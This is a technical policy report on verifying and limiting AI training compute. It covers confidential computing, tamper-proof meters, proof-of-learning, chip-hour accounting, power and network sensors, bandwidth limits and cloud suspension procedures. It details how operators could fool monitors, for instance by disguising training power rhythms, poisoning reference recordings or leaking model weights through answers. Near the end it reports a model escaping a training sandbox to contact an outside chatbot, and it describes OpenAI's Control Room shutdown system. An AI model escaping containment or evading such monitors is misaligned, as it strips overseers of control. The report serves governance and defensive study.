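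NVIDIA already offers a confidential computing mode for H100 and H200 systems that protects eight GPUs together with the four switches that connect them, and attests the configuration of both. To keep NVLink traffic between the GPUs fast, the mode leaves it unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that someone with physical access could in principle intercept that traffic, though the necessary equipment may be hard to obtain. Some surveys understate what the hardware can now do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) stated that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support workloads on several chips, and Ansari repeated this in April 2026.

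NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but the August 2025 release notes still listed only single-GPU support for the B200 (NVIDIA, 2025). A user later confirmed in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack of 72 Rubin chips at close to normal speed.

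Independent measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing are recent. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found only one earlier public test that covered several Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100). Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells confidential AI services. NVIDIA reports minimal inference overhead in its own tests on Blackwell. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed but served language models 13–27% more slowly, mainly because data moved slowly between the GPU and the protected virtual machine.

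Training depends more on the connections between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth among four B200s by 11% to 18%, and that small messages took about four times as long. In the operation that GPUs use to combine their corrections to a model, the rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The paper reports this as a 10% loss, but it is 16%. If a training run spent a fifth of its time waiting for such exchanges, it would take about 4% longer and add roughly $4 million to the cost of a $100 million run. A developer worried about theft might accept that. But the tests covered only single machines, and a large run would also have to encrypt the traffic between thousands of them.

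None of these systems attests a compute total. The H100 does count operations, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset such counters. Even if the counters were accurate, the operator could leave some chips out of the total. If 38,200 H100s performed 10^26 operations and the operator submitted reports from only 30,000 of them, every signature would be valid, but the total would be about 7.9 × 10^25. The checker therefore needs an independent list of the chips, or proof of which ones were connected.

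Baker and colleagues also doubt that today's chips are secure enough. They cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD processors. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Existing trusted execution environments also weren't designed to resist an owner who can take the chip apart unsupervised.

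A commercial provider with a reputation to protect might still be deterred, especially if inspectors examined a random sample of chips for damage. A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have far more money and expertise for an attack.

### Counters that the operator cannot reset

O'Gara and colleagues propose adding secure meters to AI chips. Each meter would count operations, tensor-core use or memory transfers, and the user could not change the result. It would store its total in a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off.

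A chip that counts its own operations must keep the count when it loses power. Permanent memory is too slow to record every operation, and frequent writing wears it out. The chip could keep the running count in fast memory and save it to permanent memory once an hour, but an operator could then erase up to an hour of work from the count by cutting the power just before each save. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest count when the power fails.

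Ansari describes a different design by James Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks across the chip each track how much more work the chip may do. Petrie intended the blocks for chips that switch themselves off, but they could also support metering. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, although no single enclosure would protect them all.

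Petrie recommends counting clock cycles because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. But the inspector would still have to assume the utilisation and number format, as with a bill. Counting arithmetic operations separately for each format would be more informative but would require a more complicated meter.

Secure meters should barely slow a chip, since current chips already count many of the same things. The main expense would be redesigning the chips and testing their security. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it had no working prototype.

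The main weakness is that a meter measures how much computation a chip has done, not which model it was for. Two chips might each record 10^21 operations, but their meters wouldn't show whether they had trained the same model.

### A second processor beside each chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is meant to connect the operations with the model. Petrie and colleagues propose putting a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, or each small group of chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor.

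Whenever the chip sent out a result, the guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt recording how many operations were used to produce it. The guarantee processor on the next chip would add that chip's operations to the total. By the end of training, the receipts would cover every operation back to the model's random starting weights. The developer could then give a regulator a signed confirmation that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number or any of the code.

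The receipts need to record where each operation came from. Suppose two chips start from the same weights, which took 10^25 operations to produce, and then combine their results. Adding the two chips' totals would count the earlier 10^25 operations twice. An operator might also hide operations by doing part of the training elsewhere and loading the result as ordinary data. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem open but probably solvable.

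If sensors in the enclosure detected an intrusion, they would erase the private key, and the operator could no longer use the chip to sign receipts. Such an enclosure is difficult to build for AI chips because the chips give off a lot of heat, which has to escape without leaving an opening for an attacker. Technicians also couldn't open the enclosure freely to replace a broken part. False alarms would be expensive too. If each enclosure had one every ten years, a cluster with 38,200 enclosures would have about ten a day.

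According to Ansari, nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor. Relying on one processor also gives an attacker a single target.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but expect the highest standard of physical security to take several years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the processor and the enclosure as separate components, so different parties could design and make them. Future accelerators could include the processor as a small extra piece of silicon.

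A cheaper early version could use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of the enclosure. This seems the most realistic starting point for domestic regulation. But Nanos and colleagues found that customers could sometimes take control of programmable network cards in rented machines, so a card used as a guarantee processor would need much better protection.

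### Repeating part of the training

An inspector could also check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and record the data used between them. It would give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when it was saved, so that the inspector could detect any later change. The inspector would then choose pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the first and check whether the result matched the second.

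Jia and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2021 and called it "proof-of-learning". As Ansari explains, Yonadav Shavit later adapted it for regulation. In Shavit's version, firmware on the chips saves the snapshots and sends fingerprints of them to a server the inspector trusts. The resulting record is called a training transcript.

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the inspector repeats 300 of them at random. If the developer faked 100 segments, the inspector has a 95% chance of choosing at least one. If it faked only one, the chance is 3%. A developer may need to fake only one, because it could join the records of two separate runs and present them as a single run with one false transition. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining random checks with tests of every segment that take less compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

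Repeating 3% of a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 1,150 H100s for 90 days. The developer would have to trust this cluster not to leak the model, and the inspector would have to trust its results. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Storage is more manageable. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 10,000 copies of the weights would take up about 8 petabytes in 16-bit format, though repeating the training exactly would require saving other data.

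An honest provider's results may not match perfectly, because chips can produce slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by Choi and colleagues in which these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

A dishonest developer might write code that appears to train a model but copies finished weights hidden in the data. Choi and colleagues' defences include requiring a random starting point and a random data order, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data. Random ordering does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences only on a limited scale, and Ansari rates the whole approach as "requires R&D".

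Even a perfect version would cover only the training that the developer chose to declare.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

To look for undeclared training, Baker and colleagues propose accounting for nearly all the computing time at a site. The operator would declare every large workload, and the inspector would check a sample of these declarations by repeating parts of the work. The inspector would then calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

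chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Any remaining hours would limit the size of a hidden run. For example, a site running 50,000 H100s for 90 days has 108 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour at its 16-bit peak. In this example, the operator has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations and declares the work below.

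| Declared work | Operations | Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 9 × 10^25 | 40% | 63.2 million |
| Smaller experiments | 2 × 10^25 | 40% | 14.0 million |
| Answering users' questions | 1.5 × 10^25 | 20% | 21.1 million |
| **Total** | | | **98.3 million** |

That leaves 9.7 million chip-hours unexplained, or 9% of the total. The chips may have been idle or broken, but a secret training run using all that time could have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, or 4.1 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers at 60% utilisation. Both figures are below 10^26, so the inspector could rule out a separate hidden run of that size at that site during those 90 days.

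The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the declared training run actually reached 50%, it needed only 50.6 million chip-hours, which left the operator another 12.6 million that it could use for the hidden run. At that utilisation, the hidden run could reach about 4 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format, nearly three times the first estimate.

Baker and colleagues would guard against this by assuming that the declared work ran very efficiently. But honest operators would then struggle to explain all their hours. If the inspector assumed 60% efficiency for the training run and the experiments, an operator that achieved 40% would have 35 million unexplained chip-hours, a third of the total. Those hours would be enough for a hidden run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format. Better estimates of the efficiency each workload can achieve would reduce the problem, and Baker and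 colleagues suggest that inspectors could also help operators become more efficient.

Small gaps also add up. An operator that hid 1.4 × 10^25 operations every 90 days, and continued from the same checkpoint each time, would pass 10^26 in less than two years. If training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, a hidden run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations two years from now could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 1.2 × 10^26 today. The inspector would therefore have to keep reducing the permitted gap.

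An operator could instead try to explain the missing hours with work it never did. It might declare the same job twice, or submit code padded with unnecessary calculations that it skipped when it ran the job. Inspectors can look for duplicates fairly easily. Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to catch, and suggest automated tools to look for calculations that don't affect the result.

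Site-wide accounting should barely slow the chips, and most of its cost would come from keeping records, checking samples and counting the hours independently. It could work with existing chips but is not ready to use, because inspectors still lack reliable ways to estimate utilisation and detect false workloads. It also does not cover data centres the operator has kept secret.

### How long would the hardware take?

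The most widely quoted timeline comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, CNAS, 2024). According to Ansari, the paper estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop the on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, the mechanisms would have become widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032 if companies had begun in January 2024, and would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if they began at the end of 2026.

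Some of the required technology has advanced since then. NVIDIA has extended confidential computing from one GPU to eight, and Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic, which O'Gara and colleagues thought would probably be needed to protect workloads on several GPUs. Tamper-resistant metering has made less visible progress, probably because customers will pay to protect their models from theft but gain little from a counter they cannot reset.

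Four years for deployment seems plausible. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at about three years, so older chips would remain in use for some time after the new ones went on sale. Companies are also buying growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming tools will make it cheaper to keep the verification software up to date, but operators would still have to wait for new chips or fit extra equipment to the old ones.

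Governments that need answers sooner could ask for more physical access instead. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count a site's chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. This would give them a reliable figure for the site's capacity years before the chips could attest their own totals.

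## Can outside sensors check what a data centre is running?

Inspectors who enter a data centre to count its chips could also leave sensors behind. In recent tests, sensors on power supplies usually distinguished training from other work, even when the operator had disguised it. But two of the three main studies measured only one chip, and the third used simulated readings for a whole site. Network equipment could prevent large training runs by limiting traffic so tightly that chips can't work together on them.

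An inspector who distrusts the operator has good reason to want a separate sensor, because the operator can forge a chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that the operator could replay readings from a permitted workload. A meter clamped around a cable doesn't depend on the software that reports the chip's readings. To fool the meter, the operator has to change what the chips do, which usually makes training more expensive. But the inspector needs physical access to install the meter and has to protect it from tampering.

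Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. A probe on a chip's supply cable can take millions of readings a second and show the separate phases of a training step. A meter on a rack or at the building's power input might take ten readings a second. It measures many chips at once, and the power equipment between it and the chips can smooth out rapid changes, but the slower rhythm of training should still be visible.

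### The rhythm of training in a building's power

In each training step, the chips calculate corrections to the model and then exchange them. They draw roughly 30% less power during the exchange, so the power use of a large cluster rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect this pattern.

The rhythm is hard to find because it drifts. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. The method therefore divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each possible rhythm is in each piece. It then looks for the strongest path through these rhythms from one piece to the next, penalising sudden jumps. Training produces a strong path that changes gradually, while ordinary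 inference produces scattered fluctuations in which even the best path scores poorly.

The method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but 23% when it drifted moderately.

The meter can be fairly basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because each reading blended the high and low phases of a step. A system that logs power every ten seconds, as one French supercomputer does, would miss the rhythm entirely.

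Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, assuming that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24% of windows and made training take about two and a half times as long. Only varying the amount of work in each step worked well. The strongest form of this method hid 73% of windows without slowing the chips.

That disguise has a different drawback, which is that the model learns less from the same amount of computing. In tests on a language model with 30 million parameters, the strongest form needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another form, which hid 55% of windows, needed 267% more. Nobody has tested this at anything like the scale of a frontier model, but if the lower figure held there, a $100 million run would cost $193 million.

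A training run also has to stay hidden for much longer than five minutes. When the researchers combined the results from a whole day, they caught 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. Longer monitoring would probably never have caught 25 of the 200 simulated runs, because the evidence did not build up over time. These runs had rhythms within a fairly narrow range, and an operator that knew this could choose such a rhythm to raise its chance of escaping detection for a day above the 13% average.

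All of these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of inference themselves and did not check it against real recordings. In the main tests, the hidden run accounted for 90% of the computing load at its peak, so a smaller run at a busy site could be harder to find.

Other rhythmic loads can raise alarms too. In a separate test, three classifiers mistook five kinds of non-training load for training at least 97% of the time. These loads included inference requests arriving at regular intervals and the swings of a power controller. Large batches of offline inference or a small training run that the rules allowed might also raise an alarm. An alarm from the building's meter is therefore a reason to ask what is running, but it doesn't prove a violation.

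An operator could also flatten the rhythm with batteries that discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while they communicate. This wouldn't slow training, but the equipment would be expensive and wear out. Some data centres may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. The inspector could then place a meter between the batteries and the chips.

An inspector can learn little about the size of a training run even from a meter that reliably detects training. In their other study, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter might miss hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's capacity, and that repeating the declared work on similar chips could reduce this to 34%. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power could reduce it to about 6%. But the repetition helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. No outside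 method of checking that speed is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually make it possible.

### A probe on a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp looped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

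Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights. Memory speed limits this phase, so the chip draws less power than during the rest of the step. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only 38,000 readings a second, which suggests that a much simpler recorder would work.

They then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four methods. On the four models for which they report slowdowns, the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, a run that would otherwise cost $100 million would cost between about $139 million and $326 million. The detector recognised three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen examples of them.

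The fourth disguise mixed inference with LoRA, like the disguise that was hardest for Rahman and Tajdari's detector. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector recognised it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set that rule using their own recordings of honest work, so it could raise more false alarms elsewhere.

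Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. His detector learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so the inspector doesn't have to predict how the operator will disguise its training.

One researcher recorded the current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The permitted activity consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training that he inserted between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, which is encouraging, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour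 of that time.

The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. If the inspector forgets to include a permitted workload, the detector usually raises constant alarms, which reveals the mistake. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of one disguised run. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a quick test with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem.

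An inspector would therefore have to know what the chip is running while recording the reference. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code, and repeating this whenever the permitted workloads change substantially. The recordings should also cover several days, because references taken from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

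This approach suits a site that runs a few approved models, but works much less well for an ordinary cloud provider, where thousands of customers may change their code without telling anyone. An alarm also shows only that work is undeclared, so in Kimpson's tests undeclared non-AI work kept it on almost continuously.

### How the three studies compare

| Study | Scale | Realism | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
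| Kimpson and colleagues | A whole data centre, for up to 24 hours | Simulated power readings | Knows the detector; eight disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters | Real current, in five-second recordings of one workload at a time | Four disguises |
| Kimpson | One H200; one model with 168 million parameters | Real current, recorded continuously | Five disguises, none adapted to the detector; some tests with a corrupted reference |

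The building study is closest to how an inspector would probably work, but its data are the least realistic. The single-chip results may not transfer well either. When Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on his own recordings, one classified all the honest prompt reading as training. The other did so only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed a training job that shared the chip with inference. The most useful next experiment would be to meter a real cluster, which Kimpson and colleagues are planning to do.

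### What power sensors would cost

Passive sensors don't slow the chips, so the costs are equipment, installation and investigating alarms. A building's meter needs to record only about 173,000 readings a day. Scher and Thiergart estimated that sensors of this general kind would take one or two years to develop.

Putting probes on every chip would be a much bigger undertaking. For the 38,200 H100s in the earlier example, probes taking ten million two-byte readings a second from each chip would produce 764 gigabytes of data a second. Kimpson's slower recorder would reduce this to about 15 gigabytes a second, and equipment beside the chips could analyse the readings and discard them. None of the three studies gives a price. If each probe cost $1,000 to buy and install, the total would be about $38 million, or 3% of the price of the chips at $30,000 each.

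An inspector could save money by fitting probes to a random sample of chips, but the operator could avoid training on chips where it could see a probe. The inspector would therefore have to move the probes without warning.

A false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would also mean about 4,300 false alarms an hour across the cluster. The inspector would therefore have to look for many chips raising alarms together, as they would during a large training run.

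### Recording network traffic

An inspector could also install network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that standard tools can often capture traffic between nodes on Ethernet, a common type of network. The size and timing of messages would let the inspector reconstruct training jobs as Huawei Cloud does, without relying on the operator's switches.

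Recording the contents of the messages is much harder. At 100 gigabytes a second, the traffic through one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to keep random samples or process the data immediately. Confidential computing could also encrypt the messages.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes fingerprinting only the traffic that enters or leaves the data centre, which avoids some of this difficulty. The operator keeps the original data, and the inspector later checks a random sample. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

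Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because passive splitters in the optical cables let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. The device also overwrites parts of messages that could carry hidden information and releases the messages on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't use their timing as a code.

But an AI model's answers to users could still contain hidden data. The designers estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. To prevent this, inspectors would need to reproduce the model's answers almost exactly. The system also doesn't prevent hidden training inside the building, and it fails if the operator has a secret connection.

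The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, and its parts to be relatively cheap. They have not tested one in hardware. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second.

### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Bandwidth limits restrict training instead of detecting it. The operator divides its chips into small groups, often called pods, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. A group can still answer users' questions, because text uses little bandwidth, but it can't easily join a large training run, because it would have to exchange updates for the whole model with other groups.

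Scher and Thiergart compare training and inference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using groups of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, they estimate at most 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could exchange corrections 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes a second. They therefore suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction. At that limit, an exchange that should happen about every ten minutes would take 18 hours.

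The limit would also obstruct legitimate work. Images and video might need more bandwidth than it allows. Loading Llama 3.1 405B onto a group would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could use these transfers for training, but at Llama's training pace it would complete nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges, compared with the standard 500 in the original DiLoCo experiments.

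An inspector could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think limits checked this way could be ready in less than two years. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which the limit depends on what the owner has permission to do.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser limit of one gigabit a second for each rack of 72 newer GPUs, partly to leave room for images. This is about 1,800 times Scher and Thiergart's limit per chip. To compensate, a router would send each request to a randomly chosen rack, so that racks could not easily pass partial results to one another.

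Lucid Computing estimates that under its proposed system, training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual. In its example, a run that normally takes 69 million chip-hours would take about 26 billion. At $2 an hour, the cost would rise from $138 million to about $51 billion. The company used an AI research tool to produce these estimates, and nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it. The slowdown could fall to about 25-fold if the operator controlled which racks shared a router, so the company would have an auditor assign racks to routers at random.

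An honest operator would mainly lose flexibility. Loading a six-terabyte model through a one-gigabit connection would take about 13 hours. AI agents would have to run their code and search the web from machines outside the rack. Customers could not train a model across several racks, even for permitted purposes, so a provider would have to reserve the restricted racks for inference.

Neither design prevents training inside one group. At 34% utilisation, 128 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, more than the 10^23 threshold above which Executive Order 14110 would have required reports on biological models. By Lucid Computing's figures, one of its newer racks could perform about 2 × 10^24 in the same time.

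## Can a provider suspend a training run, and at what cost?

A provider can stop any customer's machines, because it controls the accounts, the network and the power. Stopping one training run without disturbing the customer's other work is harder. A provider that can't see its customers' code or data cannot stop a particular model wherever it runs. A mistaken stop on a large cluster would cost several hundred thousand dollars if the provider reversed it the same day, and tens of millions if a dispute over it lasted a month. A developer that had copied its partly trained model elsewhere could resume training with another provider if it could find enough chips.

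### Four ways to stop a customer

The mildest action a provider can take is to refuse new capacity, either by turning down an order or by lowering the customer's quota, which is the most it may rent. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could withhold computing power for a run above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government. This would work for a customer that needed a new cluster, but not for one that already rented enough chips for inference and switched them to training.

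Suspending an account stops everything the customer runs. The provider has to cancel the customer's passwords and shut down the virtual machines or, on bare-metal servers, cut the network connection or switch off the power. Cancelling passwords alone would not stop a run in progress, because it doesn't need anyone to log in. Heim and colleagues rate account suspension "highly feasible" because providers already use it widely and have both physical and software control of their hardware. But their experience is mostly with ordinary customers, and stopping tens of thousands of linked chips safely takes more planning.

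To stop a single job, the provider has to know which machines the job uses. In a managed service, the provider's own software launched the job and can cancel it. On a bare-metal cluster, the provider might have to identify the job's machines from network traffic, as Huawei Cloud did. Disconnecting even one of them would then interrupt the run, because every training step waits for all the chips.

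The interruption might not last, because large clusters recover from faults automatically. CoreWeave advertises software that takes failing nodes out of service and redirects work to keep customers' jobs running. A provider would have to turn off such recovery for the job it wants to suspend, or its software might restart the run.

Heim and colleagues consider it impossible at present for a provider to stop one model wherever it runs, unless the provider looks at code or data. Their example is an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, whose copies could be running in many accounts at once. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that power readings can reveal a model's family, but two models with the same design and different weights would look nearly identical. A provider that could read stored files could search for an exact copy of the weights, but changing a single weight would defeat a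 simple file comparison. Heim and colleagues think that stopping a specific model may become possible with some technical effort.

### What cloud contracts already allow

Providers have given themselves broad powers to suspend customers. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, quotes a clause that lets Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspend all or part of a customer's service immediately on giving notice. The grounds include a security risk to anyone, possible harm to Amazon's systems or other customers, and possible legal liability. The customer gets no service credits for the suspension, and AWS may end the agreement if the customer doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. AWS also requires customers, including resellers, to suspend any of their own users who cause a breach of the agreement.

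Google normally emails a warning to the owner of a project (a subdivision of a customer's account) and may suspend the project if the owner doesn't respond in time. In a security emergency, it may suspend a project without warning. It promises to answer appeals within two business days. Resellers of Google's cloud services can suspend a customer through a web page or an automated command. In September 2026, Google widened its grounds for suspension to include some customers who pay in arrears and seem unlikely to pay, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

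Providers' suspension terms deal mainly with fraud, unpaid bills and attacks. A provider that discovered an unreported training run would probably have to rely on the clause about legal liability, or add a rule about AI development to its terms, as Heim and colleagues suggest. The largest AI developers also negotiate their own contracts, which may give them more protection against sudden suspension.

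In September 2025, Microsoft used such powers against a large customer. It disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance, but left the ministry's other services running. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

### An orderly stop

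California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required providers to be able to shut a customer down "promptly", but it did not set out a procedure. An orderly stop could go as follows:

1. The provider confirms the order through a channel that it and the authority agreed in advance, and at least two employees approve it. This protects customers against a forged order or a single dishonest employee.
2. Staff identify the machines from rental records, check the traffic for linked machines in other accounts, and find out what else would stop.
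3. The provider blocks large outgoing transfers, then gives the customer a deadline for saving a checkpoint.
4. It turns off automatic recovery and halts the machines in groups.
5. It preserves the rental records, network logs and stored files.
6. It holds the checkpoint until the authority or a court decides whether the customer may remove the weights.

The provider has to block outbound transfers before it warns the customer, or the customer could copy the model elsewhere before the suspension. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a checkpoint with 12 bytes per parameter would take up about 4.9 terabytes. A customer could send that over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under seven minutes, which is less than half of a 15-minute warning period.

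The provider also depends on the customer to save a usable checkpoint, because on most rented clusters only the customer's software can do so. A customer might refuse, or save a damaged file. In an emergency, such as a model attacking other systems, the provider should skip the warning and halt the machines at once. The customer would then lose the work done since its last checkpoint, which is usually not much.

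The provider can preserve the stored files without reading them, keeping any encrypted files intact while the authority seeks the keys from the customer. The chips lose the data in their memory when the power goes off, so the final checkpoint may also be the best evidence of what the customer was training.

### How OpenAI stops its own jobs

OpenAI has built a system that can stop individual jobs quickly. An incident on 20 September 2026 showed the need for such a system. One of the company's research models escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped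 it by hand.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research computers and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's wider approach, including alignment, isolated environments for models in research, and monitoring.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room blocks a training job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because this software temporarily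 stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The system "fails closed", meaning it refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier model research, and the company is extending it to other research.

The 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. If the system had worked in September at its current speed, and the employee had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the problem began instead of nearly three hours. Detection would have taken most of those 19 minutes.

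Control Room also stops a model from producing output, which isn't quite the same as stopping training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, needs a constant supply of output and would soon stop. Pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, doesn't depend on requesting output in this way. OpenAI's description therefore doesn't establish that Control Room could stop a large pre-training run.

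A cloud provider couldn't easily copy this system. OpenAI wrote the software that runs its models, so it can check permission at every request, and it knows what each job is for. A provider sees only the machines and perhaps their traffic. Failing closed would also be much riskier for a provider, because one fault could stop every customer's jobs at once.

However, a provider has an advantage if the developer can't or won't act. A developer can disable its own system, but it can't easily prevent the provider from cutting off the network. The safest arrangement would probably let the developer stop individual jobs and the provider stop the machines as a backup.

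### What a mistaken stop costs

The direct cost of a mistaken stop is:

cost = number of chips × hourly rent × (idle hours + hours of work lost since the last checkpoint)

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting a cluster of 38,200 H100s costs $76,400 an hour. The table shows what the customer would lose in five cases.

| What happens | Idle hours | Hours of work lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
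| Orderly stop, reversed the same day | 6 | 0 | $0.46 million |
| Sudden stop, reversed the same day | 6 | 1 | $0.53 million |
| Sudden stop, reversed after two days | 48 | 1 | $3.7 million |
| Sudden stop, reversed after 30 days | 720 | 1 | $55 million |
| Same-day reversal, but the provider has deleted the only checkpoint on day 60 | 6 | 1,440 | $110 million |

The costs are proportional to the rent, so they would be 50% higher at $3 an hour than at $2. An idle hour at a site the size of Meta's Prometheus would cost about $1.5 million.

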